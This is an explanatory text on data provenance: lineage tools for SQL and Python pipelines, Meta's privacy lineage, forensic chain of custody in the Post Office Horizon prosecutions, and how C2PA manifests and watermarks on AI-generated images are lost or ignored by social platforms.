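The annotations stay in the database unless the team exports them as well. Buneman, Khanna and Tan's slides *Data Provenance* (2001) already described provenance as typically lost when people copy or transform databases. ProvSQL has a token for each row, which the team could export in an extra column. But the token only points to a record kept by the database, so it is useless to anyone who has the file but no access to the database. ProvSQL also lacked an export to PROV when Sen and colleagues described it, though a similar system, GProM, had one.

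More information can be lost inside the Python script. *Learning Lineage Constraints for Data Science Operations* (Zhao, 2025) gives the example of moving a table from pandas, a library for tables, to numpy, a library for numerical arrays. Numbers replace the column names, and a programmer who matches the numbers to the wrong names may treat one column as another. This is the same naming problem as in the Provenance Challenges, but between two libraries in one program.

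Even if the team carries the annotations over, they no longer describe the result correctly. The first row has the annotation t1·t5, which doesn't include HarborCruz. But if HarborCruz cuts its price to $100, the scaled price in that row rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and if HarborCruz leaves the portal, the scaled price falls to 0. The polynomial is correct for the SQL step, but the scaling step made every output depend on the whole column.

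Zhao shows how this can spoil a model's test. Developers usually set some rows aside as test data, which the model must not see in training. If they scale the column before splitting it, test rows influence the training rows, and the model may look better than it is. A lineage tool could catch the mistake by flagging any step before the split that mixes rows.

A tool can follow a value through a step only if it has information about how the step works. Database software applies a known rule when it performs a join, but it may have access only to the inputs and outputs of a function that a user wrote. Zhao points out that nobody can determine the lineage of such a black box for certain without trying every possible input. A function might add one to every number in a thousand tests and then do something different to the next number. It is safe to assume that every output depends on every input,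 but the resulting record can't show which inputs actually affected a given output.

As a compromise, Zhao proposes running the function on small, slightly altered inputs, inferring its likely pattern, and marking the result as uncertain. A developer might accept such a guess when looking for leaked test data but still insist on exact lineage before reordering a program's steps. Zhao drafted the proposal in 2023 and had not yet measured how often the guesses are right.

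### Recording every cell in Python

A more direct approach is to work out the provenance of common Python steps in advance. *Capturing and Querying Fine-grained Provenance of Preprocessing Pipelines in Data Science* (Chapman, Missier and colleagues, 2021) builds many ordinary data preparation steps from five basic operations. Two remove rows or columns, two add them, and one changes values in place.

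Each operation has a template written in PROV. The entities are individual cells, identified by dataset, row and column, and the activity is the operation. Suppose a step reads the age 24 and writes "young" in a new column. The template links the new cell to the age cell in the same row, and the software fills in one template for every row. It records only changes. The software stores the filled-in templates in a separate database as the pipeline runs and assembles them only when someone queries the provenance.

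Chapman and colleagues tested this on three pipelines that data scientists use to practise prediction, one each for credit risk, repeat offending and income. They compared the cell-level record with a coarser one made by calls placed by hand in the script. They could answer all twelve of their types of question with the cell-level record, but only four with the coarser one. For example, with either record they could tell which operation had deleted a column, but they needed the cell-level record to tell which had deleted a particular row.

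The cost depended heavily on the step:

| Pipeline | Rows in | Running time without capture | Size of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 1,000 | 0.65 seconds | 75 MB |
| Repeat offending | 7,214 | 5.0 seconds | 199 MB |
| Income | 32,561 | 8.3 seconds | 3.8 GB |

In the income pipeline, capturing provenance for a single step, a one-hot encoding, added 386 seconds, more than 46 times the running time of the whole pipeline without capture. One-hot encoding replaces a column of categories with a yes-or-no column for each category. Here it created 90 new columns, which meant about 2.9 million new cells to describe. Deleting a column added very little time.

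These figures come from a 2021 prototype, and better engineering could reduce them, but a record of every cell will always grow with the number of cells. Keeping one might make sense for a few thousand medical records, but it would be hard to justify for the text that trains a large language model.

The record is also less exact than its size suggests. When an operation changes values in place, the template links every old value in the column to every new one. In one of the paper's small examples, a step fills in one missing postcode with the most common postcode in the column. The other three postcodes don't change, yet the template treats all four new values as derived from all four old ones. Such links are mostly right for scaled prices but mostly false for postcodes. A column the size of the income dataset's would have about a billion of them if they were written out one by one.

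Analysts also had to add the capture calls to their scripts, so a forgotten call would leave a capture gap. The prototype didn't cover joins, which the database algebra handles well. A team with the travel pipeline would need both kinds of system and some way to connect them.

A cell-level record can still solve ordinary problems. Chapman and colleagues discuss a data science forum question from a user whose model predicted the same value for every row. The user had filled the gaps in the training and test data separately, using a different average for each. Comparing the distribution of values after each step would reveal the discrepancy.

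### Reading lineage from the code

Another option is to analyse the script without running it. This needs no capture calls and works on old code, even if a run would take days. *APEX-DAG* (Eggers, Żukowska and Abedjan, 2025) tries to avoid earlier tools' reliance on lists of known library functions. A tool with a list for pandas can't interpret a script that uses Polars, a newer library for the same job, until somebody extends the list.

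APEX-DAG first turns the script into a graph of how data appears to flow between variables. A neural network then labels parts of the graph as, for example, datasets, transformations or model training. It learned the general structure of such graphs from 100,000 examples, and it uses both function names and how the script uses those functions. Because reading a table looks much the same in pandas and Polars, the network should recognise the step in a library it has never seen. It also estimates how many rows each step affects.

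The design is meant to work for any programming language, but the 2025 demonstration could parse only Python. A Python parser treats an SQL query inside a script as text, so it would miss the first half of the travel pipeline. Eggers and colleagues published no figures for accuracy or speed, and they were still labelling some of the data. The approach is promising for large collections of undocumented scripts, but the demonstration doesn't show how reliable it is.

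In the Microsoft study *Schema Lineage Extraction at Scale*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 50 of the company's working scripts, written in a mix of SQL, Python and C#. For each of the 1,700 columns the scripts produce, experts recorded the source tables and columns and the code that transformed them. The researchers then asked language models to do the same.

They scored each answer from 0 to 1. Any error in the list of source columns meant a 0, and otherwise the answer could earn partial credit. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 0.418 with instructions alone and 0.673 when the prompt included a worked answer. With an expert's explanation of the reasoning as well, it reached 0.767. An open model small enough for a company to run itself, Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, came close at 0.734.

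Newer models have replaced all of these and would probably score higher. The gain from a worked explanation is harder to rely on in practice, because an expert has to write one for each type of script, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge. Even a model with a perfect score would trace only columns. It would show that the scaled price came from the price column, but not which agencies' prices affected it.

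### Lineage across a whole company

Companies usually settle for records of tables and columns. They can get these by having every tool report what it reads and writes. OpenLineage is an open standard for such reports. *Cross-Platform Data Lineage with OpenLineage, A Foundational Layer for Data Reliability* (Obuchowski, 2025) presented it as a complement to OpenTelemetry, a standard for software monitoring.

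Under OpenLineage, a tool sends an event when a job starts or finishes. The event identifies the job, the run, and the input and output datasets. Optional sections called facets add details, such as which input columns fed an output column. In the travel pipeline, the export job's event would list the two tables as inputs and the CSV file as its output, and the Python job's event would list the file as its input. A central service can then connect the two jobs, as long as both use the same name for the file.

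Getting every tool to report lineage is difficult even within one company. Meta (2025) explains that it first tried to have each of its systems send lineage to a central service. Progress was slow, so it built lineage collection into shared code libraries for use in many systems. InfoQ (2026) describes one of these libraries, PrivacyLib, which records reads and writes and sends the results to a central graph.

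Before lineage could be useful, Meta also had to list millions of tables, models and other data assets, describe their fields, and label their contents, which took several years. At first it relied on automatic classifiers that ran separately from programmers' normal work. In a later post, Meta (2025) reports that these classifiers had problems with accuracy, and that late labels often caused confusion and unnecessary work.

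The first post follows one sensitive item, the religion that a user enters in Facebook Dating. Meta may use it to suggest matches but not to personalise its other products, so engineers need to find every place it reaches. On the web, they begin with static analysis, which traces possible paths through the code. Some of these paths never run, so the analysis reports some flows that don't happen.

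Meta's Privacy Probes tool detects actual data flows by comparing, for a sample of requests, the values that enter the system with the values that reach logs and databases. If "Atheist" goes in and comes out unchanged, or "Buddhist" goes in and turns up inside a longer record, the tool reports a flow with high confidence. But if "Catholic" and "Christian" go in and only a count of 2 comes out, the tool finds no match, even though the count came from those two values. Meta therefore keeps a second, noisier list of every input and output in the same request, which people review.

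In its data warehouse, Meta logs SQL queries and analyses them to find which columns feed which. Some logs record only a read or only a write, and the software pairs these using details such as the job's identifier. For AI systems, the software reads the settings of training jobs, which can show, for example, that a table containing users' religion went into the model that ranks possible matches.

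So Meta combines declarations by tools, analysis of code and comparison of observed data. Each of these makes different errors:

| Source of lineage | Links it tends to miss | False links it tends to add |
|---|---|---|
| Declared by tools | Steps in tools that send nothing | Links from a whole table when a job used only part of it |
| Inferred from code | Steps that depend on values known only when the program runs | Paths that never run |
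| Inferred from observed data | Transformed values, and requests outside the sample | Values that match by coincidence, such as two unrelated fields that both contain "yes" |

Which error is worse depends on the purpose. Someone who has to keep data about religion out of advertising should worry more about missing links, so it makes sense to combine all three methods and accept some false alarms. An engineer who wants to know why a number looks wrong has less use for a hundred possible causes. Meta found that its raw lineage overwhelmed the engineers using it, so it built a tool that lets them rule out irrelevant branches step by step.

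Ruling out an item also removes everything downstream of it, which saves a lot of work, but one wrong decision could hide a whole branch of real flows. Meta's safeguard is a separate system, Policy Zones, which controls how data may flow while programs run. Meta measures how much of its infrastructure the lineage system covers, but its account includes no figures for coverage or errors, so outsiders can't judge how complete the lineage is.

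The system has kept growing. Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) describes its use for generative AI products. Jha and Aydin (2026), in *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis*, report that the graph has billions of links and is also designed to support analysis by AI agents. However, links between columns and models are too coarse to show whether a model trained on a particular user's entry.

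## Chain of custody and the Post Office Horizon records

Meta's engineers trace data inside their own company, where a wrong link mostly creates extra work for them. In a criminal trial, a wrong record can send someone to prison, and the other side has every reason to challenge it. Investigators therefore keep a *chain of custody*, a provenance record of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what each person did with it. The British Post Office had a process of this kind for data from its Horizon computer system, with sealed files and signed witness statements, but courts still convicted innocent people based on that data.

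### How investigators keep digital evidence usable

Suppose the police seize an accountant's laptop in a fraud case. Starting it up would change log files and timestamps, so a specialist removes the disk and connects it through a write blocker, a device that lets a computer read a disk but not write to it. The specialist then makes an *image*, a copy of every bit on the disk, including the remains of deleted files, and immediately computes a hash of each. If the hashes match, the copy is exact. The original goes into a locked store, and examiners work only on copies. If anyone doubts a copy, the examiners can check its hash again.

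Someone also has to keep a log. Under ISO/IEC 27037 (2012), the international guidelines on collecting and preserving digital evidence, the log gives each item a unique identifier and lists who had access to it, when and where, and who took it out of storage and why. It also lists any unavoidable change, who made it, and the justification. Under the guidelines, examiners should also document their work in enough detail for another examiner to repeat it and get the same result.

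American guidance is similar. NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006) also covers machines that investigators can't switch off without losing the evidence in memory. Copying the memory changes the machine slightly, so the investigator has to record each command.

Investigators often have no disk to seize when evidence is online. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), from the United Nations human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, advises them to save a web page's address, source code, pictures and videos, to record who collected them and when, and to hash the files.

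Since December 2017, Rule 902(14) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence has let a qualified person certify in writing that a copy of electronic data matches its source, usually by comparing hashes, so nobody has to testify about the copying. The committee behind the rule noted that the certificate settles only whether the copy is authentic, so a defendant can still argue that someone else put the files on the drive.

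As with Ana's photograph, a matching hash doesn't show that the content was true. If the accountant's books were false when the police arrived, an exact copy of them is false too. A match also doesn't show who typed an entry or whether a relevant file had already gone missing.

### From the counter to the courtroom

The Post Office introduced Horizon in 2000 to handle sales and accounts in its branches, and Fujitsu ran the system. Subpostmasters, who ran most branches under contract, were responsible for shortfalls. When a branch had less cash than Horizon recorded, the Post Office usually demanded that the subpostmaster pay the difference, and it prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters.

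A group of subpostmasters sued the Post Office. Mr Justice Fraser ruled on the system's reliability in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019). The Post Office argued that Horizon was robust and extremely unlikely to have caused the shortfalls, which it blamed on carelessness, mistakes or crime in the branches. A public inquiry later obtained detailed statements from Fujitsu about how it had handled the data.

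In the original version, Legacy Horizon, which branches used until 2010, the record of a sale took this route:

1. The counter terminal wrote the sale to a message store. Riposte, a messaging program from another company, copied it to the branch's other counters and to Fujitsu's data centres.
2. At the data centre, an audit program wrote a further copy to an audit file. The system computed a checksum for the file, which Fujitsu called a "seal", and stored it in a separate database.
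3. When the Post Office wanted evidence, it sent Fujitsu an Audit Record Query, or ARQ. A Fujitsu analyst retrieved the files, checked the seals, rebuilt the message store and exported selected fields to a spreadsheet.
4. The analyst burned the spreadsheet to a CD and posted it to the Post Office, with a witness statement if the Post Office had asked for one.
5. The Post Office passed the data on to the court and the defence.

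Much of this comes from the *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited*, by Fujitsu director William Paul Patterson (2023). He found nothing in the company's procedures to suggest that Fujitsu saw how the Post Office shared the data after step 4.

Fujitsu (2012) said that the separate checksum would reveal tampering and that a lost record would leave a gap in the numbered sequence. In a later draft, Fujitsu (2017) explained that any change to an audit file would invalidate its seal. This is sound practice, similar to how police handle a seized disk. But the seal came at step 2, so it also preserved any errors from step 1.

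### Entries that the branch did not make

Fujitsu's support staff could add transactions to a branch's accounts remotely, and did so to repair faults. Torstein Godeseth, Fujitsu's chief architect for the Post Office account, called this an operational necessity that staff carried out in a controlled way. The two sides disagreed about whether anyone could recognise these entries afterwards.

The Post Office first claimed that inserted entries were easy to spot. Godeseth said in his first witness statement that an entry inserted in Legacy Horizon would have a counter number above 32, which no real counter had. Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer, had told him this, but it was wrong. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu support engineer, gave evidence that Fujitsu staff could also insert entries at the branch counter. Fujitsu's witnesses corrected their statements in early 2019, weeks before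 the trial.

When a transaction was inserted at the counter, Riposte attached the counter's real number and the user ID of whoever was logged on, which could be the subpostmaster. Fraser concluded that the branch would appear to have made the transaction, both to the subpostmaster and to anyone else looking at the same records. He called this evidence extremely important to the whole litigation.

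It was a false record from the start, and the checksum at step 2 would then have certified it as unaltered.

Godeseth said staff tried to label their insertions, for example by using counter number 11 for a correction to counter 1 or by adding a note to the audit data. He accepted that a subpostmaster couldn't see such notes. When staff inserted an entry at the data centre instead, the raw audit data identified them, but the standard extracts left that information out.

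In November 2007, a branch counter recorded a sale of $1,000 in foreign currency, worth about £484, with no matching payment. Uncorrected, the error would have given the branch an unexplained gain. With the Post Office's approval, Fujitsu inserted an equal and opposite entry, along with a comment that the branch could not see. A Fujitsu employee wrote in the fault report that it was "best that the branch is not advised".

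After the repair, the branch showed a loss of $1,000. A Fujitsu engineer recorded it as a genuine loss at the branch, unrelated to the correction. Fraser found this "simply insupportable". Fujitsu had made two corrections, one to the branch's records and one to the Post Office's central accounts. The amounts should have been the same, but the second was for $2,080, and the branch's loss was close to the difference between them. The Post Office's lawyers argued that the second correction had nothing to do with the branch's accounts. Fraser rejected this because the documents didn't support it and no witness had given evidence of it.

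Nobody can tell how often staff changed a branch's accounts. Horizon Online, which replaced the older version in 2010, had an especially powerful level of access called APPSUP. The whole support team of about 30 people had it for many years, although internal documents said they shouldn't. They used it 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, about once every working day. Fujitsu kept no logs of such privileged access before 2009. Until July 2015 the logs recorded only when someone logged on and off, and both sides' experts agreed that even the later logs were of little use.

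Before the trial, the Post Office's solicitors had said that staff had used a purpose-built correction tool 2,297 times, but that only one use had changed a branch's accounts. Fraser agreed that there was only one documented case, which had the subpostmaster's consent, but he called the tool a sideshow because APPSUP and similar roles let staff do far more. Fujitsu's witnesses described the uses of those roles as support work, and most of them may have been, but the capture gap is too wide for the logs to confirm it.

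### Incomplete files and repeated rows

Checksums can reveal changes to a file, but not whether it was complete when the checksum was made. *First Witness Statement of Gerald Barnes* (2023), by a Fujitsu developer, describes a fault reported in December 2007. Every evening at seven, a program locked the message store while it wrote its own transactions. Other programs that needed the store could then fail without reporting an error, and the files that reached the audit archive were incomplete.

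The software wrote an error to a log and carried on. Barnes calls this "really bad error handling", because it is better to produce no results than incorrect ones. He adds that the audit system was not at fault. That is a fair point, but it wouldn't have helped a defendant, who saw only the extract.

Fujitsu fixed the fault in September 2008. It also checked the event logs behind 195 extracts for a locking problem and found 27 instances of concern. According to Patterson, Fujitsu's analysis found that none had affected branch transactions or balances. The company reviewed its standard witness statement at the time and added no mention of the problem.

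Some losses were easier to notice. In 2001 Fujitsu found that it couldn't read its tapes for several days of August 2000 at either of its data centres. It sent one tape away for analysis, and the courier lost it. Backup tapes eventually reduced the gap from six days to less than one. Fujitsu also began reading each tape back after writing it and keeping two copies at each centre. The two companies later settled the dispute for £150,000.

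Other problems arose in making the extracts. In 2003 an operator's error left whole days out of the data for two branches, Forest Gate and Urmston. Because the source files still existed, a colleague could extract the data again the next year, and a third employee compared the two versions.

The Horizon audit data no longer exists for the case of Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster whom the Post Office sued. Fujitsu kept audit data for 18 months until January 2004 and for seven years after that. It didn't suspend deletion until 2014, so its archive now begins around June 2007. Barnes suggests testing the spreadsheet from Castleton's case by producing it again with different software, but nobody can do so without the audit data for the relevant day in February 2004.

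In 2010 the extracts had too many rows instead of too few. Horizon's audit process had always stored some messages twice, and the old retrieval software discarded the repeats, but new software introduced that January kept them. In June, Fujitsu analyst Penny Thomas found duplicates in about a third of the extracts made with the new software. Deleting identical rows wasn't safe, because a customer who posted several identical items also produced genuine rows that were identical. Each message had a unique number that would have distinguished duplicates from genuine repeats, but the spreadsheet didn't include it.

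Affected extracts had already gone to the defence expert in two criminal cases, including that of Seema Misra, the subpostmaster at West Byfleet. Fujitsu's commercial director wrote to a colleague that he didn't want to tell the Post Office that it couldn't rely on branch figures. Jenkins argued that they had to tell the Post Office as soon as possible because the data was evidence in prosecutions, and Thomas told it on 30 June. The companies agreed to add the unique numbers to the spreadsheets for the time being, and to explain in witness statements that the duplication came from the audit process and had not affected any transaction at a counter.

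### The reversal at Lepton

On 4 October 2012 a customer at the Lepton branch paid a British Telecom bill of £76.09 by withdrawing £80 from a bank account, and received £3.91 in change. Horizon's records also showed a reversal of the bill payment. The Post Office charged the subpostmaster £76.09. He paid but denied making the reversal, and hired a forensic accountant.

Helen Rose (2013), in *Horizon data, Lepton SPSO 191320*, investigated for the Post Office, where she was a fraud analyst. She compared three sources:

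| Source | Who held it | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Credence, the Post Office's management data | Post Office | An "existing reversal" under the subpostmaster's user ID, a type that requires someone to enter the number of the original transaction |
| Standard ARQ spreadsheets | Fujitsu, on request | A reversal in one file and, in another, a "recovery" of the earlier session at the same moment |
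| Raw logs | Fujitsu | A code, 118, which meant that the system's recovery process had made the reversal |

Jenkins explained to her that Horizon had saved the payment, but then something failed, perhaps the connection or the terminal. When the subpostmaster logged on again, the recovery process automatically reversed the payment. Jenkins thought the system was "behaving as it should", though he acknowledged that the clerk might not have been told what to do and that either the clerk or the customer could have lost money.

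So the standard extract did contain clues, if the reader knew to compare two files and what "recovery" meant. Rose could see the recovery in the files only after Jenkins had explained the incident, and he conceded that the spreadsheet might not make it easy to confirm. The clearest evidence, the code, was in the raw logs. Rose's report also puts the reversal at 10:37, five minutes before the payment at 10:42, and she doesn't explain why.

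Rose wrote that she fully believed Horizon was working properly. But she worried that the Post Office was using the basic extracts in court and, without knowing what else to ask for, might not be "giving a true picture". She recommended marking every reversal the system had made, and Jenkins thought an extra column would be relatively simple to add. At the 2019 trial, Angela Van Den Bogerd, a senior Post Office manager, said she didn't believe anyone had acted on the recommendation.

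An internal email of June 2013, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), described only a "remote possibility" that the matter could be a problem for using the data. The Post Office's solicitors took it more seriously the following month. In a letter also released by the Inquiry, they told another law firm that they had reviewed a criminal case, due at Truro Crown Court the next day, in light of Rose's report and another on Horizon.

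In her witness statement six years later, Van Den Bogerd still denied that Horizon, and not the subpostmaster, had issued the reversal in error. Under cross-examination she agreed that the system had generated it, but explained that she had meant the recovery had worked as designed. Fraser didn't accept this explanation and considered her statement the exact opposite of what had happened. Even if the recovery did work as designed, the Credence data still attributed the system's action to a person.

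Another problem at Lepton was that the Post Office normally didn't consult the better record, the audit data. Its lawyers argued that retrieving this data before every correction to a branch's accounts would be slow and disproportionate, and the subpostmasters' own expert agreed. Fraser accepted that too, but could see no good reason not to consult the data in a serious dispute, above all before a prosecution. Fujitsu charged for requests beyond a yearly allowance, and some Post Office documents suggested that the cost discouraged people from asking.

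He described the audit data as the best evidence available, and it was better than Credence, which didn't record every keystroke. He also called it a complete and accurate record of everything that had occurred. That description is hard to reconcile with his own findings on inserted transactions, and even harder to reconcile with the faults Fujitsu described to the inquiry in 2023.

### Who answered for the data

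A chain of custody depends on people who can answer for each step. Andy Dunks, a Fujitsu security analyst, gave evidence on how the company extracted audit data. His witness statement said that "the system" had been working properly at all material times, or that any fault had not affected the information in it, but he wasn't sure which system he meant when counsel asked him.

Jenkins's statement in Misra's case, almost nine years earlier, had contained nearly the same paragraph. Dunks first denied that Fujitsu had a party line, then said the wording might come from a standard statement. He said his team's job was to extract the data and pass it on securely, and added, "It's not our concern of what's in the data." Fraser found that Dunks had tried to mislead him and that the paragraph was "meaningless assertion".

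Dunks could vouch for the handoff from the archive to the Post Office, but in the paragraph he also vouched for everything before that handoff. An American certificate under Rule 902(14) is safer because it covers only the copying, although a jury could still take it as proof of more than that.

Problems with extracts continued after the judgment. In January 2024, The Independent reported evidence from Barnes that Fujitsu had supplied an unreliable spreadsheet in a subpostmaster's appeal, which was still under way. He thought it "highly likely" that nobody would have noticed if the subpostmaster had not produced his own giro cheque report.

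Patterson reported that Fujitsu had identified about 2,400 ARQ requests since November 2002 and had not been able to check the reliability of the data supplied for each one. He also said Fujitsu could not confirm that ARQ data alone was enough for a subpostmaster to tell whether Horizon had been working correctly.

### What a shared forensic format would have changed

Passing records between forensic tools can be difficult because their export formats often don't match. For example, one program may recover messages from a phone while another builds a timeline. CASE (Cyber-investigation Analysis Standard Expression) is an ontology, an agreed set of terms and relations, for passing records between such tools. It describes items such as files, messages and accounts, as well as investigators' actions. For each action, a record can include who performed it, the tool, the time, the inputs and the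 results, much as PROV links agents, activities and entities.

CASE developed from an earlier forensic format and extends a broader vocabulary for computer security. The Linux Foundation, which took on the project, says CASE builds on a model from the Netherlands Forensic Institute and includes constraints that let software check whether a record is well formed. The developers were also working on translators for common forensic tools, a mapping to PROV, and a way to link an investigator's conclusions to the evidence and its chain of custody.

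CASE appeared too late for most of the Horizon prosecutions, but it could have helped with the extracts. An export at Lepton could have listed the recovery process as the performer of the reversal and the subpostmaster's account only as the one logged on. Fujitsu could have added a rule that rejected any reversal without a performer. CASE also gives each item an identifier, so a shared identifier would have distinguished a message stored twice from two identical parcels. A record of each extraction, with its date range and source files, would have made the missing days at Forest Gate easier to find.

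All of this assumes that Fujitsu's software would have copied the right fields into CASE. The spreadsheet format already allowed system reversals to be marked in 2013, when Jenkins thought that would take only one more column. A required field would have made the omission harder to overlook, but someone would still have had to decide to require it.

CASE would not have helped with the transactions inserted at a branch counter, because the source data already attributed them to the subpostmaster and an export would have repeated the error in a valid record. CASE also couldn't have restored the messages lost to the evening lock or shown what support staff did with APPSUP, since nobody had captured that information. It would not have made the Post Office ask for the audit data either. Finding an inserted transaction requires a second record that Fujitsu's staff could not write to, such as the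 branch's paper receipts or a bank's own record of the same payment.

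## How an AI label is lost when an image is posted

Many of the Horizon records were false or incomplete before anyone exported them. Pictures from the large AI generators usually start out with a correct record, but it can be lost before the pictures reach viewers.

Suppose Carla asks ChatGPT for a picture of a flooded street, saves the file and posts it on several social networks that have promised to label AI content. Whether her followers see a label depends on what OpenAI put in the file, how much of that reaches each network, and what that network's software checks for.

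### What the generator attaches

OpenAI has attached C2PA manifests to its images since 2024 and now also puts an invisible watermark in the pixels, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA (2025), writes the standard for manifests. Each manifest has three parts: *assertions*, which are statements about the file, a *claim*, which connects the assertions to a signer, and a *claim signature*. For Carla's picture, the process goes roughly like this:

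1. OpenAI's software writes the assertions. Every manifest must have one that lists actions, which in this case is "created". The software also notes that an AI model made the picture.
2. It computes a hash of the picture and stores it in the other compulsory assertion, called the *hard binding*.
3. It builds the claim and signs it with OpenAI's private key. A certificate from an approved authority links that key to OpenAI.
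4. It can add a time-stamp from an independent service, which shows that the picture and its manifest existed at that moment. Without a time-stamp, the manifest stops being valid when the certificate expires.
5. It puts the manifest in the file.

To check the picture, software looks for the manifest, verifies the signature, confirms that the signer's certificate is on a list of trusted certificates, and recomputes the hash. OpenAI's checking service then returns the issuer, the model and the time of creation. A picture can pass the check even if the assertions in its manifest are false.

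A manifest can also contain the picture's earlier history. If Carla adds a boat in Photoshop, the program writes a new manifest with a new hash and lists the original picture as a *parent* ingredient. If the boat came from another photograph, that is listed as a *component*. Her prompt to ChatGPT could appear as an *input*. Photoshop checks the original's manifest as it adds the ingredient and records the result, so a reader can trace the history from the newest manifest to the oldest, as with PROV's wasDerivedFrom. If she uses a program that doesn't support C2PA, a later program can still sign a new manifest, but the history will have a gap.

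The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, defines an older and simpler mark, a metadata field named Digital Source Type. Its value for a picture made by an AI model is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". The field is unsigned in a photo's ordinary metadata, so anyone with a metadata editor can change or delete it.

A watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels that people can't see but a matching detector can find. OpenAI uses SynthID, which Google DeepMind developed. A screenshot copies the pixels without the metadata, so it loses the manifest but may keep the watermark.

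| Mark | Where it is | What it can contain | What can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA manifest | Signed metadata | Signer, time, tools and edit history | Any program that saves only the pixels |
| Digital Source Type in ordinary metadata | Unsigned metadata | A code for how the picture was made | The same programs, or a metadata editor |
| Watermark | The pixels | A sign of origin or a short identifier | Heavy compression, cropping, filters, or redrawing by an AI model |

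### Two audits of the labels

Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, tested whether these marks lead to labels. For an audit published in October 2025, it spent three weeks putting up 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about 33%.

Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled content from its own in-app tool but no other AI videos. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, which poor coordination between companies can't easily explain.

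Meta, Pinterest and TikTok would speak only on background, and they did not dispute the findings. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe and is a leading figure in C2PA, said that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. In that case, Carla's followers see no label even though the record arrived intact and the platform read it. An outside test can't distinguish this from a platform failing to read the record.

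For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator's Alexios Mantzarlis made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, and Google was attaching C2PA metadata more consistently.

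The result also depended on the device used for the upload. Some marks may disappear before a platform receives the file. *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reports that, in earlier tests, saving an AI-generated video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere stripped the metadata. Cropping also caused labels to be lost. Carla could therefore lose her label accidentally by saving the picture before posting it.

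### Who writes which mark, and who reads it

IPTC (2026) used the March results to work out which marks each platform looks for. Comparing platforms helps to show whether a mark was lost during upload or the platform failed to read it. If Pinterest labels a Meta AI picture and LinkedIn doesn't, the mark can evidently survive an upload, and LinkedIn's software most likely ignores it.

OpenAI and Google used IPTC's codes inside a C2PA manifest, while Meta AI put the code in the ordinary metadata field. The platforms' software differed just as much:

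| Platform | C2PA manifest | Ordinary Digital Source Type field | Labelled in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Read | Ignored | 67% |
| Pinterest | Read OpenAI's but not Google's | Read | 67% |
| YouTube | Read at least OpenAI's | Ignored | About half |
| TikTok | Checked on upload | Ignored | About a third |
| Instagram | Apparently ignored | Read | 15 of 105 images |

LinkedIn and Pinterest both scored 67%, but LinkedIn recognised everything from OpenAI and Google and missed Meta's content, while Pinterest recognised content from OpenAI and Meta and missed Google's. Each would score about that if a third of the posts came from each company's tools. In a feed full of Meta AI pictures, LinkedIn might label almost none and Pinterest nearly all of them, so the 67% is weak evidence of how either would do on real traffic.

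Pinterest's trouble with Google's manifests came from differences within the C2PA standard. OpenAI and Google followed different versions of the specification, and Pinterest's software couldn't read the more complex assertions in Google's manifests. Pinterest can fix this for new uploads by updating its software. The workflow systems that both exported PROV had a similar problem, because the shared standard still let them describe things differently.

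Instagram's score is harder to explain, because ignoring C2PA would only make it miss the pictures from OpenAI and Google. If about a third of the 105 images came from Meta AI, roughly 35 should have had the field that Instagram does read, but it labelled no more than 15. Some of the Meta AI images may have lost the field before upload, or Instagram may have read it without showing a label.

Meta has a seat on C2PA's steering committee, yet it did not seem to attach manifests to content from meta.ai. LinkedIn therefore had no manifest to read, which is a capture gap. IPTC recommends that every generator write both marks, which looks like the easiest improvement. If Meta had done this, LinkedIn would probably have labelled Meta's pictures without any change to its own software. IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, thought the platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow" and lacked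 only the will.

Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, reports that Instagram is now making creators more responsible for labelling their AI images and videos. A creator's declaration has the advantage of not depending on what happened to the file, but someone who wants to pass off a fake flood as real has no reason to declare that it is AI-generated. Meta also plans to use Content Credentials to label camera photos on Instagram, including those from Google's Pixel phones, according to IT Brief. Instagram will have to read C2PA manifests to do this.

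### Why websites remove the record

The platforms have said little publicly about why they drop metadata. After the October audit, Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, asked companies to name any genuine technical obstacles so that others could help overcome them.

In a guide for news organisations, IPTC (2026) describes C2PA metadata as "removable by design", because many tools and platforms remove metadata for legitimate reasons and forcing them to keep it might harm compatibility and users' control over their files. It adds that websites produce several versions of each image for different screens, using software that often strips metadata unless configured to keep it.

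Privacy is another reason to remove metadata, which can reveal exactly where and when someone took a photograph and may put that person in danger. C2PA includes a way to redact such details, but many tools don't yet support it well. IPTC therefore advises news publishers to strip all C2PA metadata when they publish a picture and add a new manifest containing only what they are willing to vouch for. This protects the photographer but deliberately removes the record linking the picture to the camera, so readers have to trust the publisher about everything that happened to the image before publication.

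Even a platform that wants to keep the manifest can't just copy it into a resized image. If Pinterest shrinks Carla's picture and puts OpenAI's manifest in the smaller file, the file fails the check because the manifest's hash belongs to the full-size picture. Pinterest would have to sign a new manifest for each size and list the original as the parent. It would then be vouching for its own processing, which is a bigger commitment than leaving the existing metadata in place.

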